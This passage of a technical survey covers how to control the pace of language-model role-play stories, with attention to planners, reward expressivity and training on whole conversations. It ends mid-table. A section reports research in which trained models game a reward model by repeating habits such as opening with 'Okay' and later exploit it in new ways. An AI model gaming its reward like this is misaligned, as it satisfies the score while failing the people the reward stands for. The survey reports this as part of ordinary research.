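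Strong emotion raises these ratings, so a patient who was at maximum distress for all 15 turns might also score well on shock, fear and breakdown. The ratings don't measure whether the patient's intensity followed the Director's numbers from one reply to the next. The Director also has no stored path and chooses at each turn how the emotion should develop, so each choice could be sensible and the overall course could still be one that nobody asked for.

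In preliminary tests with other small open models, the patient repeated nearly identical phrases from turn to turn even though the Director's signals had changed. Wu and colleagues attribute this to repetition that reinforces itself over a long conversation. A new instruction from a planner at every turn may therefore not be enough to overcome the influence of the model's own earlier replies.

*EmoTrace* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser path to generate counselling conversations as training data. Its planner assumes three stages: initial impact, turbulence, and integration, in which the client comes to terms with the emotion. After each exchange, it infers the client's stage from the transcript, assesses how the counsellor's last reply might affect the client, and suggests a direction and intensity for the next message. Two judge models gave the resulting conversations 4.74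 out of 5 for emotional change, compared with 4.21 for the best of four existing datasets.

That score covers only the conversations the researchers kept. They discarded any that missed a stage or stayed in one too long, which left 1,114 conversations from 1,423 client profiles. If each profile produced one conversation, about a fifth failed the check. A user who is 25 exchanges into a story can't throw failures away as researchers building training data can.

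### Evening out an outline before the story begins

Some planners run before the first exchange. *Improving Pacing in Long-Form Story Planning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, CONCOCT. It addressed a common fault in story outlines written by language models, where one item might cover a whole journey and another a single conversation.

CONCOCT relies on a classifier M(a, b), which estimates the probability that text b is more concrete than text a. The researchers trained it on summaries of whole chapters, which are vague, and of single paragraphs, which are detailed. The outline is a tree, and L is the set of items that the system hasn't yet expanded. The concreteness of an item n is its average score against the others:

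C(n) = Σ M(l, n) / (|L| − 1), summed over every other item l in L

At each step, the system asks ChatGPT to break the lowest-scoring item into smaller events. It rejects any new event that isn't sufficiently more concrete than the item it came from. When the researchers turned outlines into stories, they gave every item a passage of the same length, so an even outline should spread events roughly evenly across passages.

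People compared these outlines with ones that ChatGPT had expanded level by level, and found CONCOCT's pacing more consistent in 61.5% of short outlines, 65.0% of long ones and 57.2% of excerpts from the finished stories, where 50% would mean no difference. The gain may be modest because the classifier often disagreed with people. It was right 90% of the time on summaries like those in its training data, but only 55% of the time when distinguishing an item that people had marked as too vague from others in the same outline.

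The models are old, and the method aims only for uniform pacing. Wang and colleagues point out that writers often slow down for major events on purpose. The outline also works only if nobody interferes with the story. If the heir goes to the cellar at exchange 5, a plan that puts her there at exchange 20 is out of date.

### Pace set by the designer

The exchange thresholds mentioned at the start, from *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents*, belong to a planner that works during play. Its pacing agent has five levels of pressure.

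| Exchanges so far | Pressure on the story |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | None |
| 5–6 | Encourage sharper developments |
| 7 | Prepare for a structural change |
| 8–13 | Require a new location, a reveal or an escalation |
| 14 or more | Steer toward a resolution |

The thresholds are fixed, but the agent also reacts to the transcript. It forces a change of scene if the user has picked the same option more than once in the last eight messages, and forces the plot forward if two successive story summaries are identical. It then checks the finished reply. If a required change is missing, the software adds a change, such as a reveal or a new goal, to the stored scene.

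These checks test only whether a story has stalled, not whether it is moving too fast. With the rushed ghost story, the agent would do nothing to slow the early exchanges and would later push for even more change.

Even stalling remained a problem. The researchers reviewed eight stories that Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model in their test, had produced with simulated users, and found stagnant scenes in six. They also found that intrusions by the pacing system weakened one user's immersion, and that one scene developed too fast for a quiet user. One set of thresholds seems unlikely to suit everybody.

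A user can end the story by asking, but can't change the designer's thresholds. If the count runs from the start of the ghost story, the agent would begin steering toward a resolution at exchange 14, 16 exchanges before the ghost may appear. Letting users set their own thresholds would be technically simple, though the writing model might still fail to follow the new pace.

### When the player leaves the script

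A planner may also have to choose between keeping to the planned plot and following the player. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan et al., 2026) tests this conflict with plots from 100 films. Each plot comes with an ordered list of steps, a set of established facts, and rules such as "the betrayal occurs after the alliance". One model narrates while another plays a character who tries to skip ahead, accuses people without evidence or otherwise pushes the limits of the story.

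After every reply, an auditor model checks whether the narrator has contradicted a fact, broken a plot rule or ignored the player. The narrator may block the player's attempted action but must acknowledge it. The game ends at the first confirmed conflict or after 100 turns. GPT-5.2 did best of the six models, but only 42% of its games were still going after 20 turns. Very few games with any of the models met every required goal, though newer models may do better.

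Dividing the share of the plot covered by the number of turns gives a rough measure of each narrator's pace.

| Narrator | Average turns | Plot covered | Plot covered per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 9.9% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15.4% | 1.0% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 12.1% | 1.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 10.3% | 3.6% |

The figures in the last column aren't strictly comparable, because conflicts cut games short and the opening steps of a plot may be easier to complete. Still, the differences are large, even though the models narrated the same 100 plots. At GPT-5.2's rate, 40 turns would cover about 12% of a film, so a planner would have to speed GPT-5.2 up to finish the plot, but might have to slow Kimi down.

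The researchers also ran GPT-4o mini with a cooperative player, and with HiAgent, a memory system that condenses earlier events.

| Setup for GPT-4o mini | Average turns | Games with a broken plot rule | Games with an ignored player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial player | 22.2 | 26% | 13% |
| Cooperative player | 46.1 | 9% | 18% |
| Adversarial player, with HiAgent | 30.1 | 4% | 38% |

Cooperation doubled the length of the games, but most still ended in conflict. HiAgent kept the narrator much closer to the plot, but the narrator ignored the player almost three times as often. Ma and colleagues suggest that the condensed memory loses the details of what the player did. A planner for the ghost story could fail in the same way, keeping dread on its planned path but ignoring the player's actions. For example, the player might have the heir run for the cellar, and the next reply might have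 her still reading in the library.

Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM*. They compared three ways of managing an interactive *Little Red Riding Hood*: improvising freely, searching for a way out whenever the story reached a dead end, and letting the other characters act on their own. No approach was best on all four criteria (the player's freedom, the system's control, the author's intent and robustness).

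A planner that sets a target for dread should conflict with the player less often than one that sets a target for events. A film plot may require the hero's capture, and a player who avoids capture breaks that plot. But a model can write a scene at dread level 4 in either the cellar or the library, so the planner can let the heir choose the room and adjust what she finds there.

The planner also needs a reliable estimate of how far the story has progressed. When Ma and colleagues used three auditors for GPT-4o mini's games, average progress through the plot was 16.6%, 10.6% and 7.7%. Some of the difference arises because stricter auditors end games sooner. But if auditors also give different estimates for the same transcript, a planner might slow the story down or speed it up depending on which auditor it uses.

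### Letting people set the course

In animation, an artist draws the important frames, called keyframes, and an assistant or a computer fills in the movement between them. *Narrative Keyframing for Generative Creative Writing* (Zhang and Davis, 2026) applies this idea to stories. Writers describe the main plot events and set a character's traits at some of them, for example self-doubting at the start and confident at the end. The system can suggest the traits in between, which the writer can edit, and GPT-4.1 writes the prose.

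For the ghost story, a user might set dread at 1 for exchange 1, 5 for exchange 20 and 9 for exchange 40, with the first sight of the ghost at exchange 30. This is easier than setting a target for each of the 40 exchanges, and dread can rise unevenly. A user who wants a long quiet opening can add a second low value at exchange 15.

Twelve writers used the system and a more conventional tool with character sheets and chatbots, for 30 minutes each. They rated their control at 6.42 out of 7 with keyframes and 5.33 with the other tool, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). In a direct comparison, they clearly preferred keyframes for shaping a character differently at different points in the story. These ratings measure how much control the writers felt they had, not how closely the prose followed the keyframes.

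In a separate blind test, three experienced writers compared 30 pairs of stories, each with one story made by the keyframing method and one by GPT-4.1 working from the outline alone. A majority preferred the keyframed story in 25 pairs. When a rater preferred the GPT-4.1 story, the reasons included pacing that held the tension better, because the added character detail in the keyframed story could slow it down. Controlling one property of a story may therefore disturb another that the writer hasn't set.

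The system writes stories for a reader, not conversations with a player. In a chatbot story, the same person is often both author and player, and someone who schedules the ghost for exchange 30 can't be surprised when it appears. A planner could accept a looser request, such as "some time in the last third", and choose the exact exchange without revealing it.

*ELSEWISE* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) deals with stories that one person writes and others play. The writer describes the world and adds rules in plain language, each with a condition and an effect. In an example about a duckling and a bullying goose, if the duckling tries to leave the pond, one rule makes it realise that it has to stay. After each round, the software checks every rule and steers the story toward the effects of those whose conditions are met. These rules react to the player, but a rule does nothing if its condition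 is never met.

Authors also need to see how stories unfold under their rules. Elsewise simulates players with different styles, and a language model labels each round of play by the level of a property the author has chosen, such as low, medium or high for tension. A chart shows how the playthroughs move between those levels over time. If the chart showed that dread reached "high" by round 10 in most playthroughs of the ghost story, the author could add a rule to delay it.

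In a study of 12 people with backgrounds in game design, software or art, the charts helped participants anticipate what players would experience and control the range of possible stories more than a tool that only let them test-play. The charts used simulated players, and each playthrough stopped after five rounds. Five rounds are enough to notice a rule that never fires, but the rushed ghost story has only just reached the footsteps by then.

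## What a reward model for single replies can and cannot represent

A planner corrects the pace from outside the writing model. A developer could instead train the writing model to keep the pace the user asks for, but this requires a reward that is higher when the pace is right. Most preference training scores one reply at a time. Whether such scores can reflect a user's request about pace over 40 exchanges depends on what information they are based on and how training uses them.

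In the standard setup for training a reward model, which Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, also use, each training item has an input x, a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻. The reward model r is fitted to the formula

P(y⁺ preferred) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. In a conversation, x can be the whole history before the reply.

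### Scores that depend only on the reply

Suppose the score ignores the history, so a reply gets the same score wherever it occurs. A conversation of T exchanges then has the total

R = r(y₁) + r(y₂) + … + r(y_T)

R is a sum, so rearranging the replies can't change it. If the score depends on dread alone, a story with dread of 1, 2, 3, 4 gets r(1) + r(2) + r(3) + r(4), and a story with dread of 4, 3, 2, 1 gets the same total, whatever r is. The same is true of the even ghost story and its reverse.

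Such a total can still distinguish some stories. The rushed story has many more replies at dread 9 than the even one, so if the score falls as dread rises, the even story gets a higher total. But a story that stays at dread 1 would get a higher total still. Repeating the best-scoring kind of reply 40 times always gives the highest possible total, so the even story can at best tie for it.

Many training methods discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor below 1 for each step of delay. This makes the order of replies matter, but it doesn't help much. If the score equals the dread and the factor is 0.9, the rising story gets 8.1 and the falling one 9.0, so putting the frightening replies first scores higher. If the score is minus the dread, the rising story beats the falling one, but constant dread of 1 beats both.

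Adding the exchange number to the reward model's input helps more. A score of −(dₜ − gₜ)², where dₜ is the dread at exchange t and gₜ is the target, is highest when the story follows the requested path exactly. A reward that depends only on the reply and a counter can therefore represent a fixed schedule, but not some other wishes.

### Markov rewards and the choice of state

In reinforcement learning, an agent moves through a series of states, taking an action and receiving a reward in each. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the latest step, meaning the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such rewards can express. They defined a task as a set of acceptable behaviours, an ordering of behaviours, or an ordering of trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions).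 For each definition, they proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

The counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent should take each action exactly once. In the ghost story, this corresponds to a user wanting the ghost to appear exactly once, at exchange 30 or 31. The state is the exchange number, and a and n are the rewards for showing and not showing the ghost.

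| Story | Wanted? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost at 30 only | Yes | a₃₀ + n₃₁ |
| Ghost at 31 only | Yes | n₃₀ + a₃₁ |
| Ghost at both | No | a₃₀ + a₃₁ |
| Ghost at neither | No | n₃₀ + n₃₁ |

With or without discounting, the two wanted totals add up to the same number as the two unwanted ones, so the wanted totals can't both be higher than both unwanted totals.

A wish for a steady pace has the same problem if the user doesn't mind which pace it is. Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter which. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward can rank all four ways of doing this above every other behaviour. They also tested random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Under nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no Markov reward that could express them.

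These results depend on what the state includes. If it also records whether the ghost has already appeared, the reward can be +1 for a first appearance and −1 for a second, which gives both wanted stories a total of 1 and both unwanted ones 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a general tool for this called a reward machine, which keeps just enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov. For scene length, the memory would be the number of exchanges since the last scene change.

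*Turn-PPO* (2025), a training method for conversations and other multi-turn tasks, defines the state more broadly, as the full interaction history plus the latest query, and the action as the whole reply. With that state, a reward can depend on anything in the transcript and still be Markov. The theorem by Abel and colleagues therefore limits a reward based on one reply and a counter, but not one based on the full transcript. They left history-based rewards aside partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with length that such rewards may be hard to learn.

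### How rewards for single replies can add up to any utility

Let U be any function that gives a transcript a number, such as how well it matches the requested pace. Let hₜ be the transcript through exchange t, and set U to 0 for the empty transcript h₀. Now reward each reply with the change in U:

rₜ = U(hₜ) − U(hₜ₋₁)

The total over the conversation is

[U(h₁) − U(h₀)] + [U(h₂) − U(h₁)] + … + [U(h_T) − U(h_T₋₁)] = U(h_T)

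Every term except the last cancels, so a reward given one reply at a time can represent any utility over whole conversations, provided the reward can depend on the history.

In the table, U is the slope of dread so far, set to 0 after a single exchange. All three stories use the same four levels of dread, so their total scores would be equal if the score ignored the history.

| Dread | Slope after each exchange | Reward for each reply | Total |
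|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 4, 2, 3 | 0, 3, 0.5, 0.4 | 0, 3, −2.5, −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0, −1, −1, −1 | 0, −1, 0, 0 | −1 |

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the same construction and state when it works. They start from a person's preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories. Four classical axioms guarantee a utility whose expected value matches those preferences:

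- Completeness: the person can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: preferences don't run in circles.
- Independence: mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is preferred.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The telescoping reward needs nothing more, but it may require complete memory of the history. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom. If t·A means history A with step t added at the start, it requires

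U(t·A) − U(t·B) = γ(t) × [U(A) − U(B)]

for some γ(t) between 0 and 1. An earlier event may weaken a preference about what follows, but it can't reverse it. The user who wants one appearance breaks this rule, because whether they want the ghost at exchange 31 depends on whether it appeared at exchange 30. Bowling and colleagues show that the two-state counterexample fails for this reason.

Most preferences about pace seem compatible with the first four axioms. One exception is a reader's preference for a mix of slow and fast stories over all slow or all fast ones. This violates the independence axiom, because the preference is about a collection of stories and no utility for single conversations can express it.

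The choice of U also matters. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a runner who is rewarded for beating the previous day's time but not penalised for getting slower. The runner's best strategy is to improve and slip back repeatedly. Rewarding each rise in dread without penalising each fall would similarly encourage a story that swings between terror and calm. An equal penalty for falls fixes this, but the total is then the net change in dread, which is the same for the even and rushed stories.

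Some training methods for AI agents already reward the change each step produces. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trains a model to search for evidence. After each search, another model writes an answer from the evidence so far, and the reward is the change in that answer's score. *TRACE* (2026) rewards changes in estimated value, and in its basic form an agent can't raise its total reward by adding redundant steps.

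### Learning a reward from whole trajectories

Even if a suitable U exists, a developer has to learn it from data. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) tested this on simulated agents. The reward model received only a total score for each trajectory and had to infer the reward at each step.

In the Timer task, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps. Each step in the treasure zone costs a point during the first 50 steps and earns a point after that, much as the ghost is unwelcome before exchange 30 and welcome later. In the Key task, the treasure is worth something only if the agent has already fetched a key. The reward model's input at each step was the agent's position, which shows neither the time nor whether it has the key. The missing information had to come from a memory m:

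total = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, mₜ₊₁), where mₜ₊₁ = δ(mₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

Here s is the position and a is the action. The model learns both the reward R and the rule δ for updating its memory.

On the Key task, a model without memory predicted total scores with a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.36 to 0.49 for three models with memory. One of the three learned only to predict totals. Its reward for each step was its prediction at that step minus its prediction at the previous one, as in the telescoping construction. This model predicted totals best, but its step rewards were about as inaccurate as those of the model without memory (errors of 0.010 and 0.011). The other two models learned step rewards directly and had errors of 0.001 and 0.002.

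Telescoping is exact, but a learned U may be unreliable on unfinished trajectories if it was trained only on complete ones. A reward model for stories probably needs training examples that stop at exchange 10, 20 or 30 as well as finished stories.

The scores in this study came from programs that knew the true reward. People usually find it easier to compare two things than to give exact scores, and they make mistakes. When Early and colleagues swapped some of the labels, their best model generally still beat the one without memory until at least 30% were swapped. They didn't test the model with human labels.

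### Choosing the best next reply

If training considers only the next reply, a reward can add up to the right total and still produce the wrong story. In this invented example, the heir stands at the cellar door, and the model can either have the ghost's hand open it or let the footsteps stop outside. The immediate score is the change in U after this reply.

| Reply | Immediate score | What the player does next | Later score | Final utility |
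|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hand opens the door | 8 | Anything | 3 | 11 |
| The footsteps stop | 6 | Opens the door (70%) | 9 | 15 |
| The footsteps stop | 6 | Leaves the house (30%) | −1 | 5 |

Showing the hand has the higher immediate score and gives a final utility of 11. Letting the footsteps stop gives an average of 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12. The greedy choice is therefore worse, even though the scores in every row add up correctly.

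The problem disappears if each reply's score is the expected final utility:

Q(h, y) = the expected value of U(h_T), given history h and reply y

The scores are then 11 and 12, and choosing the better next reply also gives the better story. But Q depends on how the player and the model will continue. Suppose the current model wastes the suspense after the footsteps stop, so the final utility is only 10 when the player opens the door. The expected value of stopping the footsteps then falls to 8.5, below the 11 for showing the hand. A score based on a model that rushes can therefore discourage restraint that a better model would use well. Developers would have to update the estimates as the model improves.

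*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), which trains models to ask users useful questions, combines both kinds of score. Each question receives an immediate reward for the information it brings in and a lookahead value, which is the average final result over several sampled continuations. CollabLLM's simulated continuations serve a similar purpose.

### What ordinary comparisons leave open

A reward model that reads the history can therefore represent pace in principle. The obstacles are what the model learns from its data and how training uses its scores.

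*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives the standard training formula, which contains only differences between the scores of two replies to the same prompt. Adding any amount c(x) to the score of every reply to a given history x leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Even when every label is correct, ordinary comparisons therefore don't settle whether a score of 2 after one history is better than a score of 1 after another.

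This is harmless when a developer trains on single replies, because all the candidates share a history. It can matter when training adds up scores over a conversation. If a reward model adds one point to every reply once dread has reached 9, it still correctly ranks replies that share a history, but the rushed story gets 30 extra points and the even story gets none. A neural network's scores won't be arbitrary in practice, but the comparisons don't rule out this kind of bias.

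An experiment with simulated counselling shows that letting a reward model read the history isn't enough to prevent repetition. Baldo and colleagues trained a model against a reward model based on psychologists' preferences, and the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. This opening is a fault only when it is repeated. The reward model might have penalised the repetition if the history had contained the trained model's own replies, so the researchers also trained on conversations with up to four of those replies. The reward model scored each reply given everything before it, and the reward was the average score.

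The reward kept rising, but scores on a separate counselling benchmark rose and then fell, as they had when the researchers trained on single replies. Some of the same habits came back, including asking several questions at once. In a separate test, the researchers added about 15,000 comparisons aimed at the known habits to the original 30,000 or so and retrained the reward model. It could still be exploited, mostly in new ways. These results fit the view that better data and a better objective matter more than access to the conversation history, though they don't isolate the cause.

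### What the training data would need

The first requirement is conversation histories of the right length. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *MUSIC* that most standard preference data consists of single-turn pairs, or of longer conversations that differ only in the final turn. Their own training conversations had at most 2,048 tokens, enough for about five exchanges of 400 tokens. The ghost story would need about 16,000 tokens. A reward model trained on conversations this short has no examples of how a story should feel at exchange 25.

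The training data also needs pairs of conversations that differ in pace. Li and colleagues create pairs that differ over several turns by simulating two conversations from the same opening. In one, software secretly changes the assistant's instructions at every turn to make its replies worse, for example less helpful or inconsistent with earlier ones. These pairs teach a reward model about quality, but it could rank many of them correctly without considering the conversation history. A pair that teaches pace should have equally good replies that differ only in order and spacing, as in the even and rushed stories.

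*InterMT* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of comparison, and both would be useful here. One compares next replies to the same history, which could teach a model to prefer a calmer reply when dread is too high at exchange 12. The other compares complete conversations that start from the same question. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the first kind covers only "local" decisions along one shared path. Comparing whole conversations also compares different histories, which the standard formula does not do.

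Finally, the user's stated target has to be part of the input. Otherwise, people who want different speeds give labels that no single score can fit. Suppose three equally large groups rank the speeds as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Slow | Medium | Fast |
| B | Medium | Fast | Slow |
| C | Fast | Slow | Medium |

Two-thirds of people prefer slow to medium, two-thirds prefer medium to fast, and two-thirds prefer fast to slow. No single score can match all three majorities, because slow would have to score higher than medium, medium higher than fast, and fast higher than slow. Dong and colleagues show that such cycles limit how well any single score can fit pooled preferences. A reward model that also receives each person's requested speed can score the same story differently for each group.

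Developers could make sure that the reward model uses the user's target by including the same pair of stories twice in the preference data, with a different target each time. Dread rises by 0.2 points per exchange in the first story and by 0.4 in the second. The first is preferred when the user asks for 0.2, and the second when the user asks for 0.4. A reward model that ignores the request ranks the pair the same way both times, so it gets only one of the two rankings right.

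## Training on whole conversations: methods and results

Researchers have begun to train chatbots on scores that each cover many replies. None of the studies below included the user's requested pace in the reward, so their evidence on steering is indirect. They do show what scoring a whole conversation captures that scoring a single reply misses, and how training on whole-conversation scores can go wrong.

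### A judge that reads the whole session

The study closest to the ghost story is DynSess, which Zhang and colleagues released in May 2026. Three annotators held 40 role-play conversations of 50 exchanges each, covering five models and eight characters. They rated each model on four qualities, including interactive ability, which means driving the story forward instead of waiting for the user. The researchers then counted how many pairs of models each automatic evaluator ranked in the same order as the annotators did. Random guessing would get about half of the pairs right.

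| Evaluator | Interactive ability | Human-likeness | Role consistency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterJudge, averaged over replies | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| CharacterRM, averaged over replies | – | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| DynSess judge, reply by reply | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| DynSess judge, whole session | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The gap is largest for interactive ability, where the judges that scored one reply at a time put most pairs in the wrong order, and smallest for coherence. This makes sense because a single reply can reveal a contradiction with the history, but it takes several to show who is moving the story along.

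The sample of five models, which make only ten pairs, is too small to trust the exact figures. A random ranking would get at least eight of the ten pairs right about 12% of the time. The reply-by-reply version of the DynSess judge also seems to lack the full version's detailed scoring rules. Removing those rules alone lowered the figure for interactive ability from 0.83 to 0.73, so most of the reply-by-reply version's drop to 0.20 still comes from reading one reply at a time.

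A "whole session" is also shorter than the term suggests. By default the judge scores ten exchanges with a simulated user, a quarter of the length of the ghost story. The judge agreed with people most at around ten exchanges and slightly less in very long sessions.

### What the judge counts as good pacing

The judge starts at 3 out of 5 and raises or lowers the score only on explicit evidence. Under interactive ability, it deducts points if the plot reaches a climax or intimacy with no buildup, or if the characters trade pleasantries for several exchanges in a row. To score a 5, the model has to balance tension and relaxation, set up suspense and bring conflicts to a climax.

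Under these rules, the judge would catch the rushed ghost story but might also mark down the evenly paced one. After ten exchanges, that story's dread has reached only about 3 and it has had no climax, because the user asked for a slow rise. The judge receives the character's profile and the dialogue, with no separate field for the pace the user wants. Even if the request appears in the dialogue, the judge has no rule for comparing the story with it.

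The simulated user makes this worse. It is instructed to act like a lazy user who replies in 10 to 20 words and doesn't start new topics. This gives the chatbot plenty of room to show initiative, as the researchers intended. But a chatbot trained this way learns that pushing the story forward is rewarded, and it never trains with a user who wants it to hold back.

### From a score to a trained model

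Zhang and colleagues used the judge to train a 32-billion-parameter model in two stages. They began by building good conversations to imitate, with what they call a lookahead search:

1. Two models, drawn from a pool of five, each continue the same conversation for ten exchanges with the simulated user.
2. The judge scores both continuations, and the software keeps the better one.
3. The search repeats from there until the conversation has 50 exchanges.

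The search looks ahead only to the end of each block of ten exchanges. It can therefore select a continuation that ends in a terrifying scene at exchange 10, even if that leaves no room to escalate in the next 40 exchanges.

The second stage used one of two training objectives. The first, DSPO, learns from the winning and losing continuations that the search has already produced. For a winner τʷ and a loser τˡ that follow the same history h, it minimises

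−log σ(r(τʷ) − r(τˡ)), where r(τ) = β log [π(τ | h) / π_ref(τ | h)]

Here π is the probability the model being trained assigns to all the character's replies in the continuation, π_ref is the same probability before this stage, and β sets how strongly the objective discourages large changes. In effect, training makes the replies in the winning continuation more likely and those in the losing one less likely.

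The second objective, GSRPO, has the model hold eight new conversations from the same starting point. Each conversation's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then raises or lowers the probability of every reply in a conversation according to that single advantage.

In the final test, the models continued 100 conversations for ten exchanges each, and three annotators rated the results without knowing which model had written them. The table compares the two objectives with their counterparts, DPO and GRPO, which score one reply at a time.

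| Training | People, overall | People, interactive ability | Judge, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating ordinary conversations | 3.22 | 3.12 | 4.02 |
| Imitating searched conversations | 3.32 | 3.21 | 4.16 |
| Then DPO, one reply | 3.22 | 3.19 | 4.17 |
| Then DSPO, ten exchanges | 3.37 | 3.23 | 4.28 |
| Then GRPO, one reply | 3.34 | 3.20 | 4.30 |
| Then GSRPO, ten exchanges | 3.35 | 3.39 | 4.46 |

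Choosing better conversations to imitate raised the overall rating about as much as any later step. DSPO beat DPO by 0.15 points, partly because DPO had made the model worse. GSRPO and GRPO were nearly equal overall, but GSRPO gained 0.19 points on interactive ability and lost a little on the other three qualities. The session score therefore seems to have shifted the model's strengths more than it improved the model overall. The best competitor, a commercial role-play model that the researchers estimate is about six times larger, averaged 3.38.

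GSRPO also wrote the longest replies of the ten models compared, at about 80 tokens, against 60 for GPT-5.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to advance the story. They count that as an improvement, but a user who wants a slow story might find the model harder to steer.

### Preferences between complete conversations

The idea of comparing whole conversations is older. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) gives the example of a seller who opens with a very high price. The message looks like a mistake on its own but may be part of a strategy that raises the final price. The paper's method, MTPO, therefore asks for a preference only after two conversations have finished. It values a reply y after a history h by

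Q(h, y) = the probability that the finished conversation is preferred to one that a comparison model holds from the beginning

minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The comparison model is the current version of the model itself, so the standard rises as training goes on.

MTPO doesn't convert preferences into a score, so it can handle cyclic preferences, like the pooled preferences of the three groups who ranked slow, medium and fast stories differently. It trains toward a model that no alternative beats more than half the time. Ignoring the penalty, that model would tell these groups slow, medium and fast stories equally often. That mix is reasonable for the pooled preferences but doesn't help someone who asked for a slow story, so the request has to be part of the input here too.

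The researchers tested the method on small T5 models in simulated conversations between a teacher and a student, with a larger model, Gemini Ultra, as the judge. Among models with 3 billion parameters, the one trained with the better variant of MTPO won 95% of comparisons with a model trained on single replies. A model trained with a more conventional reward model, which had learned from whole conversations, won 82%. For models with 770 million parameters, the figures were 72% and 55%.

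One baseline is especially relevant to whether a good enough next-turn reward would suffice. It also compared two replies at a time, but the judge saw how the conversation continued after each. In separate comparisons with a smaller judge, the baseline did no better than judging the replies by themselves, and MTPO beat it 60% of the time. The researchers suggest that its estimates go out of date as the model changes.

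In a second test, a model played a car dealer trying to get the highest price. Training on the actual price gave an average of 58.4, while MTPO reached 58.6 using only learned preferences between conversations. This suggests that comparisons can be nearly as useful for training as a number, at least when the goal is as simple as a price. No people judged either test, and the conversations were much shorter than 40 exchanges.

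### Rewards from simulated futures

*CollabLLM* (2025) keeps the single reply as the thing being scored, but scores it by what happens next. A user simulator and the model continue the conversation several times from the reply, and the reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

reward(reply) = average of R(history + reply + simulated future)

R is the sum of how well the conversation achieves the user's goal, a language model's rating of how engaging it is, and a penalty for the amount of text. To limit computation, the simulation runs for only one to three further exchanges. Two exchanges gave the best balance between benefit and computation.

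In one example, a user wants code that splits a text file into words. The model can guess what the user wants and supply code at once, or it can ask which tool the user prefers. A reward for immediate helpfulness favours supplying code at once, but a reward based on simulations of the rest of the conversation favours asking, because the question leads to code that works.

On average, the method raised task performance by 18.5% and interactivity by 46.3% over the better of two untrained baselines. The task gains were smaller in absolute terms. For example, accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. In the document-editing test, rewards based only on the immediate reply did worse than rewards based on simulated future conversation, even when they included the same measures of efficiency and engagement.

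The strongest evidence comes from 201 people who each wrote a document with one of three assistants over at least eight exchanges. Those who used the trained model reported 17.6% higher satisfaction than those who used the original Llama-3.1-8B, and they finished 10.4% sooner. Participants also rated the interaction every three exchanges. Between exchanges 6 and 9, ratings fell for the original model and rose for the trained one.

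Two further exchanges are a short horizon for a story, and whether they are enough depends on what R measures. If R includes the distance from a requested path, an error lowers the score immediately, for example when dread is 5 at exchange 3 and the requested level is 1.4. If the user asks only that the story save its worst moment for the end, an early scare may look harmless for another 20 exchanges, so the simulation would have to run much further. The penalty for text would also have to be removed or changed, since someone who wants a 40-exchange ghost story doesn't want it to end sooner.

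### Which reply earned the score

When a conversation gets one score, the score doesn't show how much each reply contributed to it. This is the credit assignment problem, and GSRPO avoids it by treating all replies alike. If the rushed ghost story gets a low score, training discourages the quiet opening in the library as much as the locked doors at exchange 6. Such errors should average out over enough conversations, because quiet openings also occur in good stories, but the signal is weak.

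Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, found a way to give each reply its own share. Their benchmark has 2,222 scenarios in which a model has to manage someone else's emotions, for instance by comforting a distressed user or repairing trust after a mistake. After every reply, the simulated user updates two numbers from 0 to 100: how strong its negative emotion is, and how willing it is to engage. The final state determines the score for the conversation. For training, the change in state after reply t also gives that reply a score of its own:

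rₜ = ½ × (fall in negative emotion / 100) + ½ × (rise in willingness / 100)

The advantage of the reply is then

Aₜ = A + α(rₜ − r̄)

where A is the advantage of the whole conversation, r̄ is the average of its reply scores and α is a weight, which the researchers set to 15. In an invented conversation with an advantage of 0.5, the four replies would receive the following credit.

| Reply | Score rₜ | Difference from the average (0.02) | Advantage |
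|---|---|---|---|
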